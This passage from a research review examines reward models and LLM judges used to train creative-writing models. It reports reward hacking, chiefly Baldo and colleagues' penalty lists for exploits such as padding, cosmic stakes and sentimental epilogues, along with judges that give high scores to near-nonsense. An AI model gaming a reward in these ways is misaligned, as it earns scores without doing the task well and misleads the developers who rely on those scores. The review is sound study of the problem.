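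This reward model belongs to the family of judges that best predicted Reddit votes in the LitBench study. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs evidently doesn't show how it will behave as a training target. People wrote the stories in those pairs, but training can lead the model being trained to write stories unlike any of them. LitBench's pairs give longer stories no advantage, but some of the high-scoring machine stories ran past 2,000 words, several times the length of a typical LitBench story. The reward model may have been trained on few stories that long.

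In the second version of the experiment, Baldo and colleagues added a search for faults, which worked as follows:

1. Every five steps, the language model GLM 5.2 read 32 recent stories, two for each of 16 prompts. It also saw their scores and whether each story was above or below its group's average.
2. It looked for faults in the high-scoring stories and wrote a short description of each. A fault had to appear in stories for at least two prompts.
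3. A second check rejected any fault that an existing penalty already covered. Each search could add at most one penalty to the list.
4. A smaller model checked every new story against the whole list.
5. The program dropped any penalty that no sampled story triggered.

The reward became

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

so a story that scored 12 and triggered three penalties received 10.5. Over 200 steps, the search produced 15 penalties for fiction. The table describes seven of them.

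| Step when added | Penalty | What the stories did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Circular, pseudo-profound dialogue | Characters exchanged dramatic lines that contradicted or merely repeated one another |
| 25 | Excessive length | The story ran well past 2,000 words, with extra scenes and epilogues |
| 40 | Cosmic stakes | A modest premise grew to planetary importance, as with a sheep whose existence kept a continent from destruction |
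| 50 | Sentimental epilogue | After the plot had ended, several more paragraphs restated the theme and closed on a poetic line |
| 55 | Dialogue as philosophy | Characters lectured one another at length |
| 95 | Instant conversion | An opponent gave up a firm position after one short speech |
| 135 | Hidden heroism | A late twist revealed that the hero's harmful act had saved many lives |

Several of these faults resemble the habits Russell and colleagues found in machine fiction, such as philosophical dialogue, stated themes and tidy resolutions. They are also some of the best evidence so far that a scoring system can reward neat plots. But GLM 5.2 inferred the faults from small samples of stories and scores, and nobody scored the same story with and without each fault.

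None of the 15 penalties targets ornate vocabulary or piled-up metaphors. Perhaps a reward model trained on readers' votes did not encourage them, as the judge in *POLARIS* did. Or the prose may have been ornate without GLM 5.2 flagging it as a fault, just as GPT-5 missed much of the text that professional editors labeled slop.

With the penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5, compared with 54.8 without them. The reward model's average score near the end of training was lower with the penalties (10.93 versus 12.19), as one would expect if they blocked some ways to earn points without writing better.

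The improvement is less certain than it appears, because GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and scored the benchmark. A model trained on GLM 5.2's penalties should score higher when GLM 5.2 is the judge, even if readers notice no difference. No human readers evaluated the stories. Baldo and colleagues checked their results with two other judges only in their second experiment, which trained a model for counseling conversations. The improvement held with both judges.

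In the counseling experiment, the researchers also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs in which the preferred reply avoided the faults they had found, then trained a new model on the repaired reward model's scores. The quality of the replies again rose and then fell as the reward kept increasing, and most of the faults were new. The repair barely changed the reward model's accuracy on test pairs (78.5% before, 78.6% after). Correcting a judge's known faults may therefore not be enough if a model will train on its scores. Expert-aligned rubrics, which made judges favor human text in comparisons of finished writing, could have the same weakness.

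### Gains on greetings and story continuations

Training on a judge's scores has produced clearer gains on a simpler task. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write short Chinese greetings for festivals and for occasions such as buying a car. They used a language model as the judge and asked people to evaluate the results.

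They first improved the judge's instructions. One model wrote poor greetings meant to pass for good ones, and the judge tried to identify them. When the judge was wrong, another model compared its answer with the correct label and suggested what to look for next time. The finished judge scored each greeting 1 or 0, and that score was the reward.

Trained evaluators, who were interns and full-time employees, rated 95.0% of the judge-trained model's greetings for common occasions as excellent, up from 57.6% before training. For less common occasions, the share rose from 53.8% to 92.4%. The judge's figure for common occasions was 96.6%, only 1.6 points higher than the evaluators'. A model trained only to imitate good greetings had already reached 90.0% for common occasions and 86.2% for less common ones, so the judge-trained model did five or six points better.

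Evaluators scored five qualities from 1 to 3, and a greeting counted as "excellent" if its weighted average was at least 2, which is a generous standard. The evaluation therefore shows that nearly all the greetings were good enough, but not whether they had become more ornate or more alike. The reward of 1 or 0 may also have helped prevent exaggeration. Once every version of a greeting receives a 1, all the advantages are zero and a more ornate version gets no extra reward, whereas a judge that scores stories on a long scale can keep rewarding more ornament.

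In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to continue stories from character profiles, the plot so far and an outline. Their reward model writes an analysis of two continuations before choosing one. It learned partly from more than 4,000 pairs judged by professional screenwriters, and it agrees with human judgments 68% of the time. The researchers report that the story model, built on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, significantly outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro in overall story quality.

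At 68% accuracy, the reward model picks the wrong continuation about a third of the time. Random errors should mostly cancel out over thousands of stories, but errors biased in one direction will accumulate, like the preference for ornament in the earlier example.

The rest of the training data could introduce consistent errors. To avoid paying more screenwriters, the researchers added pairs judged by several leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They kept a pair only if all the models chose the same continuation regardless of which was shown first. Like a panel of judges, this method keeps any preference that all the models share, so if they all favor machine-like prose, these pairs would teach the reward model to favor it too.

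### Did judges shape GPT-5's prose?

Christoph Heilig has suggested that GPT-5 writes pseudo-literary prose because OpenAI trained it to please other language models instead of people. He works outside OpenAI, so he is inferring this from how the models write and score text. In The Star, he called for more discussion of what happens when developers try to give AI systems human-like aesthetic judgment.

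The GPT-5 models that Heilig tested gave high scores to near-nonsense, so a model trained on similar scores could plausibly learn to write it. The closest parallel is StoryScope, where models trained on a judge's scores turned to purple prose. Training on judges' scores is also fairly common. Baldo and colleagues describe scores from judges with rubrics as an established alternative to reward models on open-ended tasks.

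But GPT-5's high scores for nonsense don't show whether its ornate style or its preference for ornate prose came first. If it had learned the style for some other reason, then under the familiarity explanation it would still score such prose highly. The small Qwen model also shows that a model's prose can be heavily ornate before training on a judge's scores begins, though Qwen's developer may have used similar methods earlier.

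Training on lay readers' votes could produce the same style by exaggerating their apparent preference for machine stories and large vocabularies. Baldo and colleagues' model learned to write circular, pseudo-profound dialogue from a reward model based entirely on people's votes. It also produced garbled text, which those voters probably wouldn't have liked. Human votes don't guarantee prose that people enjoy, because the model trains on predicted votes and can exploit errors in the predictions.

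To compare the two causes, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same prompts for the same number of steps, one on a language model judge's scores and the other on a reward model built from lay readers' votes. At regular intervals, readers who weren't told the source of each story would compare new stories with earlier ones and mark any sentences they couldn't understand. If only the judge-trained copy drifted into ornate nonsense, Heilig's explanation would become much more likely. If both did, no one could tell from the style alone how OpenAI had trained GPT-5.

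The readers' comparisons would also help explain any drift in the vote-trained copy's style. If lay readers kept preferring its newer stories, the drift would reflect their taste. If they began to prefer the older ones while the reward model's scores kept rising, the drift would come from errors in the reward model. Collecting new votes during training might correct those errors, since the reward model would then learn from the kind of prose it was scoring.

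Even a clear result would show only what each method can do. Finding out what happened with GPT-5 would require OpenAI's training records, especially what scored the model's creative writing and how heavily those scores counted. Stories the model wrote before and after each stage of training would also help. If the ornate style was already present before any judge scored the model's writing, judges could not have originally caused it, though they might still have strengthened it.
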